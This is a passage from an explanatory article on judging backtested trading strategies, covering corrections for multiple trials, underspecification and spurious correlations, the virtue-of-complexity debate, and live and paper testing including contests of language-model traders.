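The count should cover every variant whose result influenced the choice, including abandoned ideas, changes to the stop-loss rule and runs from an earlier version of the project. Reconstructing the count from memory is unreliable. Gencay's system sends every candidate through one program that records the result, and PROMOTE stores a fingerprint of each strategy's code and settings before any of its returns count. Both make it harder to omit a test, but neither can record one that someone ran on another computer.

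Some trials happened before the project began. A developer who tests momentum today has chosen it because other researchers tried many signals and published the ones that worked. A language model has been trained on the same literature. The project's log can't include these earlier trials, so even a careful count of trials is probably too low.

### Errors shared by every trial

The corrections also miss mistakes that affect all the strategies equally. Suppose a developer forgets a trading cost that would have reduced every annual Sharpe ratio by 0.8. Every result is too high by the same amount, so the spread between them doesn't change, and neither does the luck threshold, which the best strategy now clears more easily. The ranks don't change either, so the probability of overfitting stays the same.

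Contaminated data has a similar effect, which is why the planted oracle passed. The contrarian strategy with the ratio of 1.69 may also have benefited from survivorship bias, since it favoured stocks that had recently fallen. The checks on prices, dates and costs therefore have to come before the correction for the number of trials.

### Rejecting real but modest strategies

Critics often object that these corrections reject strategies that work, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose one of 100 strategies has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and the rest are worthless. On five years of data, the good strategy needs a measured ratio of about 1.87 for a Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 0.95, and it has roughly one chance in 400 of reaching that. It would need about 48 years of data to have an even chance. If the developer had chosen it in advance and tested nothing else, seven and a half years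 would be enough for an even chance.

The 0.95 requirement is stricter than it looks because the threshold already equals the best result expected from luck, and the requirement adds another 1.64 standard errors. If all 100 strategies are independent and worthless, one passes in only about one search in 700. Allowing one false pass in 20 searches would lower the required measured ratio from 1.87 to about 1.47. But the GPT-4.1 strategy with the ratio of 1.69 would then have passed.

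Strict thresholds may have rejected several worthwhile strategies in Gencay's experiments. The five short GPT-4.1 searches all found versions of a strategy that buys or sells when volatility breaks out of its usual range. All five versions made between 26 and 33 percent in the evaluation window but failed the threshold. These results are limited evidence of a missed opportunity, because testing five versions of one idea over the same four years amounts to little more than one test. Simply holding all the stocks over those years had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, about the same as theirs. In the follow-up, three searches that could also use company accounts selected strategies with ratios of 0.52 to 0.77 in the evaluation window, while the matching searches with a threshold certified none. The intervals in that study typically extend about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to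 distinguish a modest strategy from a worthless one.

A strategy that fails the test may therefore still have value, but the evidence for it is too weak. How much a failure matters depends on the harm done by accepting a bad strategy compared with rejecting a good one. An investor about to commit most of a fund should probably keep the strict requirement. A researcher deciding which ten ideas deserve another year of data can accept more false passes, and Benhamou and colleagues suggest controlling the expected share of false discoveries in that case.

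The best way to give a modest strategy a fair chance is to test fewer alternatives and write down the reason for each before seeing any results. Gencay did this with a trading system he already used, testing it on a gold fund. Because this was a single trial, the Sharpe ratio threshold was zero, and the system's Sharpe ratio of 0.33 from 2007 to 2016 gave it a Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio of 0.85. From 2017 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio was −0.12, compared with 1.04 for holding gold.

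## Finding under-specification and spurious correlations

Correcting for the number of trials accounts for luck, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two strategies that both pass, one of which may depend on a pattern that is about to end.

### Models that tie on held-out data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure under-specified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, meaning a random sample from the same source as the training data. The models may rely on different inputs, but their scores give no reason to prefer one.

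"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses an epidemic as one of its examples. In the early weeks, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.4 and D is 5, so both versions fit the early case counts equally well. Yet the first predicts that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 15 percent.

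In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

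Retraining can separate under-specification from two other failures:

| Failure | Score on held-out data | Retrained copies in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Well below the training score | Usually poor, as on the held-out data |
| A change in the market | High | All fail in much the same way |
| Under-specification | High and nearly equal for every copy | Some keep working and others fail |

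A market change can also expose under-specification, because the copies that relied on the broken pattern fail and the others don't.

Later research supports a narrower reading of this result, that a held-out test can separate good models from clearly worse ones and the problem is choosing among those that nearly tie. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that image classifiers with better held-out accuracy usually did better on new kinds of images too. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains several models to agree on the training data but disagree on new, unlabelled data, then uses a few labels from the new data to choose which model to keep. A trading developer could do the same with recent market data, but the labels would be later returns, which are so noisy that the choice could take years.

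### Two strategies that ten years can't separate

Noise makes ties much more common in trading than in image recognition. Suppose two strategies each have a volatility of 10 percent a year, and their returns have a correlation of 0.95. Their true Sharpe ratios are 1.00 and 0.95, so they earn 10 and 9.5 percent a year above cash. The difference between their annual returns has a standard deviation of

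10 percent × √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 3.2 percent

After ten years, the expected t-statistic of the difference is (0.5 / 3.2) × √10, or about 0.5, and reaching 2 would take about 160 years. The worse strategy will have the higher return in about 30% of ten-year backtests.

Suppose the better strategy buys companies whose customers are ordering more. The other buys companies that file their accounts early, which has happened to coincide with strong orders for ten years. When a new rule sets the same filing date for every company, the second strategy's average return drops to zero. An owner who chose it could not have foreseen this from the ten-year comparison.

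Running both strategies side by side would reveal the failure sooner. If an owner watches only the failed strategy, the drop from 9.5 percent to zero takes more than four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Comparing it with the working strategy shortens this to about five months, provided their correlation stays at 0.95. The correlation would probably fall too, which would be another warning.

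### Where spurious correlations come from

The filing-date pattern is a spurious correlation, meaning an association that doesn't persist because it reflects chance, a common cause or how the data were selected.

With enough inputs, some will show impressive correlations with returns by chance alone. If you compare 1,000 unrelated inputs with 120 months of returns, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.3 in absolute value.

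A common cause can link two things that don't affect each other. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks in the photographs. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they already thought were cancerous, so the marks predicted cancer well in the training data. The marks would be missing if the classifier were used before a doctor had examined the patient. In markets, hotel bookings might predict a retailer's sales because both depend on household income. If the hotels switch to business travellers, the bookings stop predicting the retailer's sales.

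Selecting data by a criterion that depends on two unrelated variables can create an association between them. Suppose half of all companies are profitable, half are growing fast, and the two are independent. An index admits any company that is profitable or growing fast. Every unprofitable company in the index is growing fast, but only half of the profitable ones are. A model trained on index members will learn that profitable companies are less likely to be growing fast, which is false for companies in general.

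Persistent series, which change slowly from one period to the next, often seem related when they aren't. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated series that each drifted at random. A standard test at the 5 percent level found a significant relationship in roughly three-quarters of the pairs. Two series that each drift up for five years and then down for five contain only about two independent observations, even if the file has 120 monthly rows. The problem is worst for models that predict price levels. Monthly returns have little persistence, but many of the inputs used to predict them, such as dividend yields and interest rates, are highly persistent.

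### Wrong control variables

Marcos López de Prado blames a related error for the poor results of many factor strategies, which buy stocks with a particular characteristic, such as a low price relative to book value. In *Causal Factor Investing* (2023), and with Vincent Zoonekynd in *Why Has Factor Investing Failed?* (2024), he argues that researchers often choose control variables without asking what causes what. They may then make what econometricians call a specification error, either by leaving out a confounder, which affects both the characteristic and the return, or by including a collider, which both affect.

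An invented example shows how a collider can mislead. Let x be a company's quality score, with a variance of 1, and suppose its true effect on the monthly return is positive:

return = 0.3 × x + noise

Analysts upgrade a company's rating when its quality is high and also when its share price has just risen:

upgrades = x + return + other noise

If both noise terms have a variance of 1, regressing the return on quality alone gives the correct coefficient of 0.3 and explains about 8 percent of the variance. Adding upgrades raises the explained variance to 54 percent but changes the coefficient on quality to −0.35. A researcher who prefers the better fit will conclude that investors should short high-quality companies.

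The error matters less if the developer only wants forecasts. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, explains that a model with the wrong causal structure can forecast better than the correct one. In the example, however, analysts issue the upgrades during the month whose return the model predicts, so a correctly timed backtest could not use them. If upgrades from an earlier month predict returns, a forecaster can use them without knowing why. López de Prado's argument is stronger when someone reads a coefficient as the reward for holding a characteristic and builds a portfolio on it, or when the relationship between the variables changes.

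Choosing the right controls also requires knowing the causes in advance, and the data often can't identify them. Two researchers with different assumptions will therefore choose different controls for the same returns. It is also unclear how much of the disappointing performance this error explains, since luck, trading costs and competition from other investors would have the same effect. Some researchers dispute that factor research has failed. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) finds that most published factors can be replicated.

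### The virtue-of-complexity dispute

A recent argument over very large forecasting models shows how hard it is to tell what a model has learned. Malamud, Kelly and Zhou report in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that forecasts of the American stock market generally improve as a model gains parameters, even when these far outnumber the observations. They also report large, statistically significant gains over simpler models on later data, and attribute much of the gain to the large models' ability to predict recessions.

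Their most striking version starts with 15 variables, such as the dividend-price ratio and the previous month's market return. It turns these into as many as 12,000 inputs, called random Fourier features, by taking sines and cosines of random combinations of the variables. A regression then fits those inputs to only 12 months of returns. The size of the forecast determines how much to invest in the stock market.

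With 12,000 coefficients and 12 returns, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. The regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a similar random-feature model mathematically and found that two copies with different random features could have the same held-out error but make very different predictions. A small shift in the inputs, designed to increase one copy's error, roughly tripled that error and hardly affected the other copy's.

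Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the 12-month model doesn't learn to forecast at all. When a regression has more inputs than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training data. With this many random features, the weights depend on how closely the 15 variables in each past month resemble those of the current month. The similarity of two months is approximately

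similarity = exp(−2 × d²)

where d is the distance between the two months' variables. Most of the variables change slowly, so recent months are the most similar.

| | One month ago | Two months ago | Three months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| d² in a calm period | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Similarity | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| d² if the variables are twice as volatile | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

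These distances are invented. The regression also adjusts for how much the past months resemble each other, but recent returns still receive the most weight, and the forecast still shrinks when the variables become volatile. The model therefore buys after the market has risen and reduces its position when volatility is high. This is a momentum strategy scaled by volatility, which explains why the model tends to leave the stock market before recessions.

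Nagel supports this explanation with two experiments. In the first, he altered the historical returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. The model still placed the same positive weights on recent returns, when it should have learned to bet on reversals, and it lost money relative to its market exposure. In the second, he replaced the 15 variables with artificial ones that had similar persistence and volatility but little predictive information. The model's abnormal returns on later data stayed nearly the same. A simple rule with declining weights on the past 12 months' returns, scaled by the volatility of the variables, also accounted for most of the original strategy's abnormal returns.

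*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation that partly overlaps with Nagel's. It points out that the original regression has no intercept and uses features with a nonzero average. These features can stand in for the missing intercept, so the forecast partly follows the average past return. When Guo and colleagues centred the features around zero, the forecasting power disappeared. The two explanations overlap because an average of the last 12 months' returns is a crude momentum signal.

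They also found that the large model's errors fall as it gains features, but never below those of the historical average, a forecast that needs no variables. Their mathematical results assume independent returns with constant volatility, which real markets don't have, but resampling tests on the actual data led to the same conclusion.

Before that study appeared, Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied to earlier critics in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, saying that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from its effective complexity. Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction but reach the opposite conclusion. By their measure, a regression with 1,000 features and a severe penalty on large coefficients has about one effective parameter, while an unpenalized regression with 15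 features and an intercept has 16. If the best-performing large model has very few effective parameters, its success isn't evidence for complexity.

Another part of the dispute concerns random seeds. As Nagel recounts, Berk objected in 2023 that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random draws of the features, which no investor could have earned. Buncic found in 2025 that the advantage of larger models disappears if one averages the forecasts across draws before measuring performance. To see how this can happen, suppose 100 copies of a simple model each have a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, and their returns have a correlation of 0.5. Holding all of them in equal amounts gives a ratio of 0.56. If 100 copies of a complex model each have a higher ratio of 0.5 but a correlation of 0.95, holding all of them gives only 0.51, which is worse than the simple model's combined ratio. Kelly and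 Malamud answer that a combination of many simple models is effectively a complex model.

Nagel's reversal experiment is the strongest evidence on whether the 12-month model learns, because the model's predictions would have changed if it did. The result doesn't extend to all large models. Nagel says the same method could search decades of data for similar conditions if it had a long training record, and that a model trained on many stocks at once may need fewer years. The profits from volatility-scaled momentum may also continue, but an owner who wants that strategy can test the simple rule directly.

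The choice among perfect fits can matter too. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares two ways of choosing in a related problem, pricing many assets at once. One spreads small coefficients over all the features, and the other uses only a few. The sparse version had the higher Sharpe ratio only in the largest models, so a researcher who had stopped at a smaller size would have picked the other one.

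### How much seeds and design choices matter

In *Design Choices, Machine Learning, and the Cross-section of Stock Returns*, Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024) trained more than 1,000 models to rank stocks, varying design choices such as the algorithm, the prediction target, the selection of inputs and the training window. Each strategy bought the stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted those with the lowest. Average returns ranged from 0.13 to 1.98 percent a month.

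The variation between models due to design choices was 59 percent larger than the ordinary standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having only one stretch of history. A published result from one design therefore leaves out more than half of the uncertainty about what a reasonable researcher would have found.

Under-specification explains only part of this range. Some of the designs are probably worse than others, and a long enough test would show it. Varying the random seed is a cleaner test, because nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. Changing the seed can have a large effect. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which follows the method of Malamud and colleagues, says that researchers usually need to average several hundred random draws of the features to cancel the noise.

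### Markets with nothing to find

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, tests the whole research process on artificial markets where no strategy should make money. A process that still reports significant profits on later data contains an error. The five markets are

- pure random noise
- alternating calm and turbulent periods
- prices that bounce between the bid and the ask
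- returns driven by a common factor that earns nothing on average
- volatility that rises and fades gradually.

The bid-ask market is different from the others because its recorded returns are predictable, though nobody could earn the predicted profit.

The table shows the percentage of 1,000 simulations in which several simple processes produced a t-statistic above 1.96 in absolute value. A valid process should do so about 5 percent of the time on later data.

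| Process | Random noise, selection data | Random noise, later data | Bid-ask bounce, later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals | 6.0 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Best of 100 random predictors | 99.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Buy after a fall, sell after a rise | 5.6 | 4.1 | 100 |
| Use the next day's return | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The test detects look-ahead bias and trading on bid-ask bounce. The best of 100 random predictors looks significant on the data used to select it but performs like any other random predictor on later data. Nikolopoulos therefore uses the gap between the two scores to measure how much selection inflated the result.

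One formula in the study sets the threshold for failing from the tested process's own results on the artificial markets. A process that uses tomorrow's returns has an average t-statistic of about 42 on random noise, so its threshold would be near 42 and it would usually pass. When classifying the processes in the table, Nikolopoulos avoids this problem by taking the threshold from random signals instead.

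Nikolopoulos also planted a real pattern to see whether the tests would detect it. After a large enough move, part of the move continued the next day. When a quarter of it continued and any move above one standard deviation counted, the process found the pattern in every simulation. When only moves above three standard deviations counted, it found the pattern in just 6.5 percent. Moves that large happen about once in 370 days, so the roughly 1,000 days of later data contained only about three, too few for the tests to reliably confirm a strategy that depends on such rare events.

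According to the abstract, the case studies "confirm that many apparent findings represent methodological artifacts", but the three studies support this less than that wording suggests. In the one that fits the claim, a neural network trading an S&P 500 fund had no significant advantage over holding the fund. It traded on 69 percent of days in calm markets and 89 percent in turbulent ones, and it also traded more in turbulent periods on artificial data with nothing to predict. In another, a stock-ranking strategy's profit remained significant after adjusting for the known risk premiums that were supposed to explain it. The third tested whether scores are inflated when volatility forecasts are evaluated on randomly chosen days instead of later ones. The difference was negligible, with the model explaining 21.2 percent of the variance on random days and 21.1 percent on later ones.

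### Checking a learned strategy

A developer can start by retraining the model 20 or more times with new seeds, keeping the data and all other settings the same. If the model is a language model that the developer can't retrain, the developer can instead run it repeatedly and make small changes to the wording of the prompt. The developer should keep all the results, because reporting only the best seed would be another selection from many trials.

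The copies' positions matter as well as their scores. If a strategy only buys, a simple measure of how similar two copies are is the share of capital they hold in common. Suppose both put 60 percent in Apple, but one puts the other 40 percent in Exxon and the other puts it in Pfizer. Their overlap is 60 percent. If 20 copies have Sharpe ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 but an average overlap of 30 percent, the data hasn't determined which strategy to use. The days when their holdings differ most are the ones to examine.

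Holding the average of the copies' positions makes the result less dependent on any one seed. D'Amour and colleagues caution that if some copies rely on bad patterns, the average may do worse in new conditions than a carefully chosen copy. Close agreement between copies doesn't rule out a spurious correlation, because they may all have learned the same one. Testing only different seeds also underestimates the problem, since other arbitrary choices, such as the learning rate, can lead to different models.

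In the next test, the developer breaks the link between the inputs and the returns, then repeats the whole process, including the selection of inputs and settings. Shifting the entire return series by several years relative to the inputs is better than shuffling individual days, which would also destroy the persistence of the inputs. If the real result is no better than most of the shifted ones, the strategy probably isn't using the inputs to forecast. The developer can then reverse a pattern, as Nagel did, or plant one, to check that the model learns the pattern in the altered data. Passing these tests shows that the strategy uses some relationship in the data, but that relationship may be temporary.

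Each of these tests should include a simple benchmark. The historical average matched the large models that Guo and colleagues studied. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) uses an even simpler benchmark, a forecast of zero, and notes that models of financial returns rarely explain more than 5 percent of the variance.

Developers use stress tests to look for differences that don't show up in the overall score. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds, and each has an equivalent in trading. First, a developer can score the strategy separately by year, industry and company size. Second, the developer can run the strategy without retraining in another market, such as Japan instead of the United States. Third, the developer can change an input in a way that shouldn't matter, such as restating all of a company's past prices after a share split, and check that the positions stay the same.

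A strategy's success in another market is useful evidence that its original result wasn't a local coincidence, but markets move together, so ten countries don't provide ten independent tests. Failure abroad is harder to interpret, because a strategy based on American tax rules should fail in Japan even if it is sound at home.

If one input looks suspicious, the developer can remove it and retrain the model. D'Amour and colleagues examined a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. It relied partly on the time of day when staff ordered blood tests, which depends on hospital routine as well as the patient's health. A version trained without the time stamps did equally well on held-out data, so the hospital could use it without losing predictive performance. Similarly, if a trading model does as well without filing dates, the developer should leave them out.

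When a developer removes an input, the agent may come to rely on another that is no better. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that training image classifiers to ignore one misleading cue often made them rely more on another. If the score falls sharply after the removal, the input matters, but the developer still doesn't know whether the input's relationship with returns will last.

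A useful explanation of why the strategy should make money identifies who is on the other side of the trades and why they accept the loss. For example, funds that track an index have to buy a company's shares when it joins, even if the price has already risen. The developer can check this explanation by testing whether the effect is larger for companies in which index funds hold a bigger share, and whether it appears around the date when the funds buy.

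People and language models can invent a plausible explanation for almost any pattern, so the developer should write down the predictions before looking at the data. A strategy without an explanation may still work, since traders can profit from a pattern long before anyone understands it, but its owner won't know which market change would make it stop working.

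## Testing on new data and in live markets

All the checks so far can use past data, but that data has usually also shaped the strategy, through the developer's choices and the published research behind them. Data that did not influence those choices provides a more independent test, and live trading also shows whether the agent can collect the profit.

### Four kinds of new evidence

The table lists four tests, from weakest to strongest. The stronger ones also produce data more slowly. Decades of extra history may be available at once, but live trading results accumulate only in real time.

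| Test | What it adds | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| More assets and past years | Whether the result depended on a few assets or one period | Errors in the simulator |
| Data from after the developer froze the strategy | Protection against tuning and memorized outcomes | Simulated prices and costs |
| Paper trading, with live prices but no real orders | Whether information arrives in time | Real fills and market impact |
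| Small live positions | Actual fills, fees and borrowing | Market impact at full size |

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 published stock-picking signals, all discovered on American data, and tested them in eight foreign markets. On average, the signals kept only 11 percent of their original Sharpe ratios. But the foreign samples had far fewer stocks, and a smaller portfolio is less diversified, which lowers the ratio even if the signal works equally well. A simple correction for the number of stocks raised the figure to 41 percent, and a more complex one raised it to 73 percent, so the estimate of how well the signals worked abroad depends heavily on the correction.

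Freezing a strategy means saving its code, settings, model version and rules for choosing assets, with a date that outsiders can verify, and then changing nothing. An evaluation window protects less, because a developer who revises the strategy after a poor result there has used that window's data to design it. If the agent uses a language model, the provider may update or withdraw that model during the test, and any replacement must be tested separately.

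In paper trading, the frozen agent receives live data, and a program records the trades it would have made. This exposes look-ahead that a code review missed, because tomorrow's prices are not yet available. But the program may record trades that would not have happened in a real market. Suppose the agent offers to buy 100 shares at $49.98, and the price touches $49.98 and then rises. The program records a profitable purchase. In the real market, orders for 5,000 shares might have been ahead of the agent's order in the queue, so it would have bought nothing. Its order would have filled if the price had kept falling, so a real account would make the losing trades but miss some of the profitable ones.

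Small live positions correct this, but they understate market impact. Under the square-root rule, the strategy in the earlier example would have only 0.4 basis points of impact with $100,000, compared with 4.2 with $10 million. A developer can raise the capital in steps and measure the cost at each one.

### What live trading shows quickly

The best argument for live trading is that nobody has to assume a fill price. False profits from stale prices or leaked future prices disappear, and the larger they were in the backtest, the sooner the developer will notice. The next table shows how long it takes for the average gap between the live record and the backtest to reach two standard errors, assuming the strategy has no real edge.

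| Annual Sharpe ratio in the backtest | Trading days |
|---|---|
| 11 | 8 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 252 |
| 1 | 1,008 |

So a developer could find the stale-price error behind the Sharpe ratio of 11 within two weeks, but might need four years to find that a ratio of 1 was false.

Developers can also measure trading costs quickly. If each fill differs from the price the backtest assumed by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 basis points, 1,000 independent trades give an estimate of the average difference with a standard error of about 0.6 basis points. An agent that makes 100 trades a day reaches that number in ten days.

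The main weakness of live tests is that they take years to produce enough data to measure the average return. Quantopian, a now-closed platform where members of the public wrote trading algorithms, required at least six months of later data before investing in one. Wiecki, its lead data scientist, called that number "rather arbitrary" and said some strategies might need longer. After six months, a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has only about a 17 percent chance of passing a one-sided test for a positive average return at the 5 percent level, and a strategy with a true ratio of zero has an even chance of showing a positive one.

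### How well backtests have predicted later results

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 Quantopian algorithms to at least six months of later results. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance.

This doesn't prove that the backtests were worthless, because even error-free backtests can be poor predictors of short-term results. Suppose the algorithms' true annual Sharpe ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and every backtest covers five years without any errors. The backtest ratio would then explain only about 1.3 percent of the variation in ratios over the next six months, because both records are noisy. They also found that the more backtests a developer had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of its backtest, which is better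 evidence of overfitting.

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied strategies that investment banks sold to clients. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that they selected 215 from a database of about 3,000, with an average of 10.7 years of backtest results and 4.6 years of live results. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. The study's abstract, which appears in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, reports a median fall of 73 percent.

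Luck could explain much of a fall this large. If true ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of s, and a backtest covers T years, the best estimate of a strategy's true ratio is

measured ratio × s² / (s² + 1/T)

If s is 0.3 and T is 10.7, a measured ratio of 1.20 implies a true ratio of about 0.59. The banks' strategies did worse than that. Their true ratios may have varied less than the example assumes, or other causes may have contributed.

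Published stock-picking signals have held up better. Falck and colleagues found that Sharpe ratios fell by 43 percent after publication for signals whose original ratio they could reproduce at 0.3 or higher. Those signals had an average of about 21 years of original data, for which the formula predicts a 34 percent fall.

LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, reports that the 349 bank strategies in a later study by Suhonen and Lennkh had a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 from 2008 to 2017, with an excess return of 0.80 percent a year before costs. This is less encouraging than it looks, because the two figures imply a volatility of only 0.9 percent and so probably describe a portfolio of all the strategies together. Combining many weak strategies can produce a ratio this high. If each has a ratio of 0.31 and the average correlation between them is 0.12, the portfolio's ratio is about 0.9. The equity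 strategies had a ratio of only 0.21.

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. It compares each strategy's backtested returns in the year before launch with its returns in the year after, all scaled to a volatility of 10 percent. The average return fell from 4.1 percent to 1.0 percent, which corresponds to a drop in Sharpe ratio from 0.41 to 0.10. These returns exclude trading costs, and the sample leaves out strategies that the institutions tested but never launched. Liu's employer, an asset manager, supplied the data.

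Liu then compared each strategy with the average of the others of its type, such as momentum or value. If a momentum strategy earned 8 percent before launch while other momentum strategies earned 7 percent, only 1 percentage point could reflect the strategy's own design, and the rest came from a good year for momentum. In the year after launch, 59 percent of strategies trailed their peers, and the median strategy trailed by 0.8 percentage points. Backtests had almost no value for predicting how strategies would perform relative to their peers in live trading.

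Strategies launched after an unusually good year for their type declined more. The declines of the fifth launched after the best years and the fifth launched after the worst differed by over four percentage points, but part of this gap is arithmetic. If one strategy earned 6 percent before launch and another earned 2 percent, and both earn 1 percent afterward, their declines differ by four points even though their live results are identical. An investor should discount a backtest that ends in a boom, but the four-point gap doesn't mean such strategies earn four points less once they are live.

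### Why strategies decline

A strategy may earn less than its backtest because its edge was never real, because other traders have copied it, or because the market has changed. A false edge disappears as soon as the strategy is tested on new data, even if nobody else knows about it. Copying can start only after others discover the pattern, and should reduce profits most where trading is cheap. A market change should affect similar strategies together and may have a visible cause, such as a new regulation.

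McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested how much of the decline in signals' returns came from false discoveries and how much from investors learning about the signals. Across 97 published signals, returns were 26 percent lower between the end of a study's data and its publication, when few investors knew about the signals, and 58 percent lower after publication. They treat the 26 percent as the most that false discoveries could explain, and attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned from the research.

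Falck and colleagues looked for features that predict which signals will decline. The year of publication alone explained 30 percent of the variation, and each later year added 5 percentage points to the expected decline. Later researchers may have searched harder for patterns, and later traders may have copied published ones faster, but the publication year can't be used to distinguish these causes.

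Measures of overfitting by themselves explained 15 percent of the variation in how much the signals' performance declined. Signals that took more operations to calculate declined more, as did signals that depended on a few extreme returns. Measures of how easily others could trade a signal explained 11 percent by themselves, but added only about 2 percentage points to a model that already included the year and overfitting. The original t-statistic and the length of the original data did not significantly predict the decline. Some of these results may be due to chance, because the analysis tested about a dozen predictors on at most 60 signals.

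A developer can apply the test for extreme returns to a learned strategy by multiplying each stock's position by its return each month, removing the largest 0.1 percent of that month's contributions, and then recomputing the Sharpe ratio. With 4,700 stocks, this removes about five contributions a month. The ratio will always fall because the test removes only gains, so the useful comparison is with other strategies on the same stocks.

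Liu's peer comparison helps identify market changes, which should affect the whole group, but copying can affect the whole group too. Liu used the number of similar strategies launched in the same year as a rough measure of crowding and found that it did not predict the average decline. This is only weak evidence against copying, because Liu could not see how much money followed each strategy.

### Longer and live tests of language-model traders

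In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-tested published strategies that use language models to time purchases and sales. The earlier studies had covered short periods and few stocks. Over two decades and more than 100 stocks, most of the reported advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones. Memorization should have helped the models in most of those years, which makes their poor results more convincing.

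Live contests avoid memorization but are much shorter. In the first season of Alpha Arena, in late 2025, six language models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency perpetual futures for 17 days. Qwen3 Max won, gaining about 22 percent, DeepSeek made a small profit, and the other four lost roughly 30 to 63 percent. Because the orders were real, the results included fees and slippage.

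Even if all six models were equally skilled, one had to finish first. Over 17 days in a market that never closes, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 4.6. If the models' returns were independent, luck alone would put the best model's Sharpe ratio about 6 above the group's average. The ranking is therefore almost no evidence of forecasting skill, however many trades the models made. The large losses are better evidence that several models took positions too big for their accounts.

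LiveTradeBench (2025) tested 21 language models for 50 days on American stocks and prediction markets. Models that ranked higher in general chatbot comparisons did not reliably trade better. By the same calculation, the best of 21 independent stock traders would beat the average annualized Sharpe ratio by about 4 points over 50 days through luck alone, or by about 2 if their returns had a correlation of 0.8. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which introduced Agent Market Arena, ran several agent designs with different language models in live stock and cryptocurrency markets. The agent's design affected the results more than the model did, so a contest between agents may be a poor way to compare models.

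Automated traders often differ widely in performance. Guecioueur (2023) found large differences in the later Sharpe ratios of strategies on one trading platform, even among strategies that used exactly the same information. Competition organizers can check how much of a ranking is luck by entering several copies of each agent. If copies of one agent finish first, seventh and twelfth, the ranking is weak evidence of which agent is best.

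In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues used simulations to test 12 language models on about 50 tasks. In the cryptocurrency tasks, they manipulated the market in four increasingly strong ways. Seven models scored about 33 each time, varying by less than 1 point. Giving models more time to reason raised their information-finding scores by 26 points but hardly changed their trading scores.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the seven models followed fixed strategies. Since their scores were nearly the same, the models more likely shared some default behaviour, such as trading very little, though a stable score could also mean that a model sensibly ignored the manipulation. The trade records would show which explanation is right.

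### Setting a stopping rule

Before a live test starts, the owner should decide what result would justify more capital, what result would end the test, how long the test can run, and how often anyone will check it. Otherwise, the owner can end the test after a lucky month or extend a failing one until its returns recover.

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, is one way to set the thresholds. It compares the claim that the strategy has a given Sharpe ratio with the claim that it has none. The score starts at zero, and each day the owner adds

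d × (r / σ) − d² / 2

Here d is the claimed daily Sharpe ratio, r is the day's return after costs, minus the risk-free rate, and σ is the standard deviation of daily returns. For a claimed annual ratio of 1, d is 0.063, so a return one standard deviation above zero adds 0.061 and one the same distance below zero subtracts 0.065.

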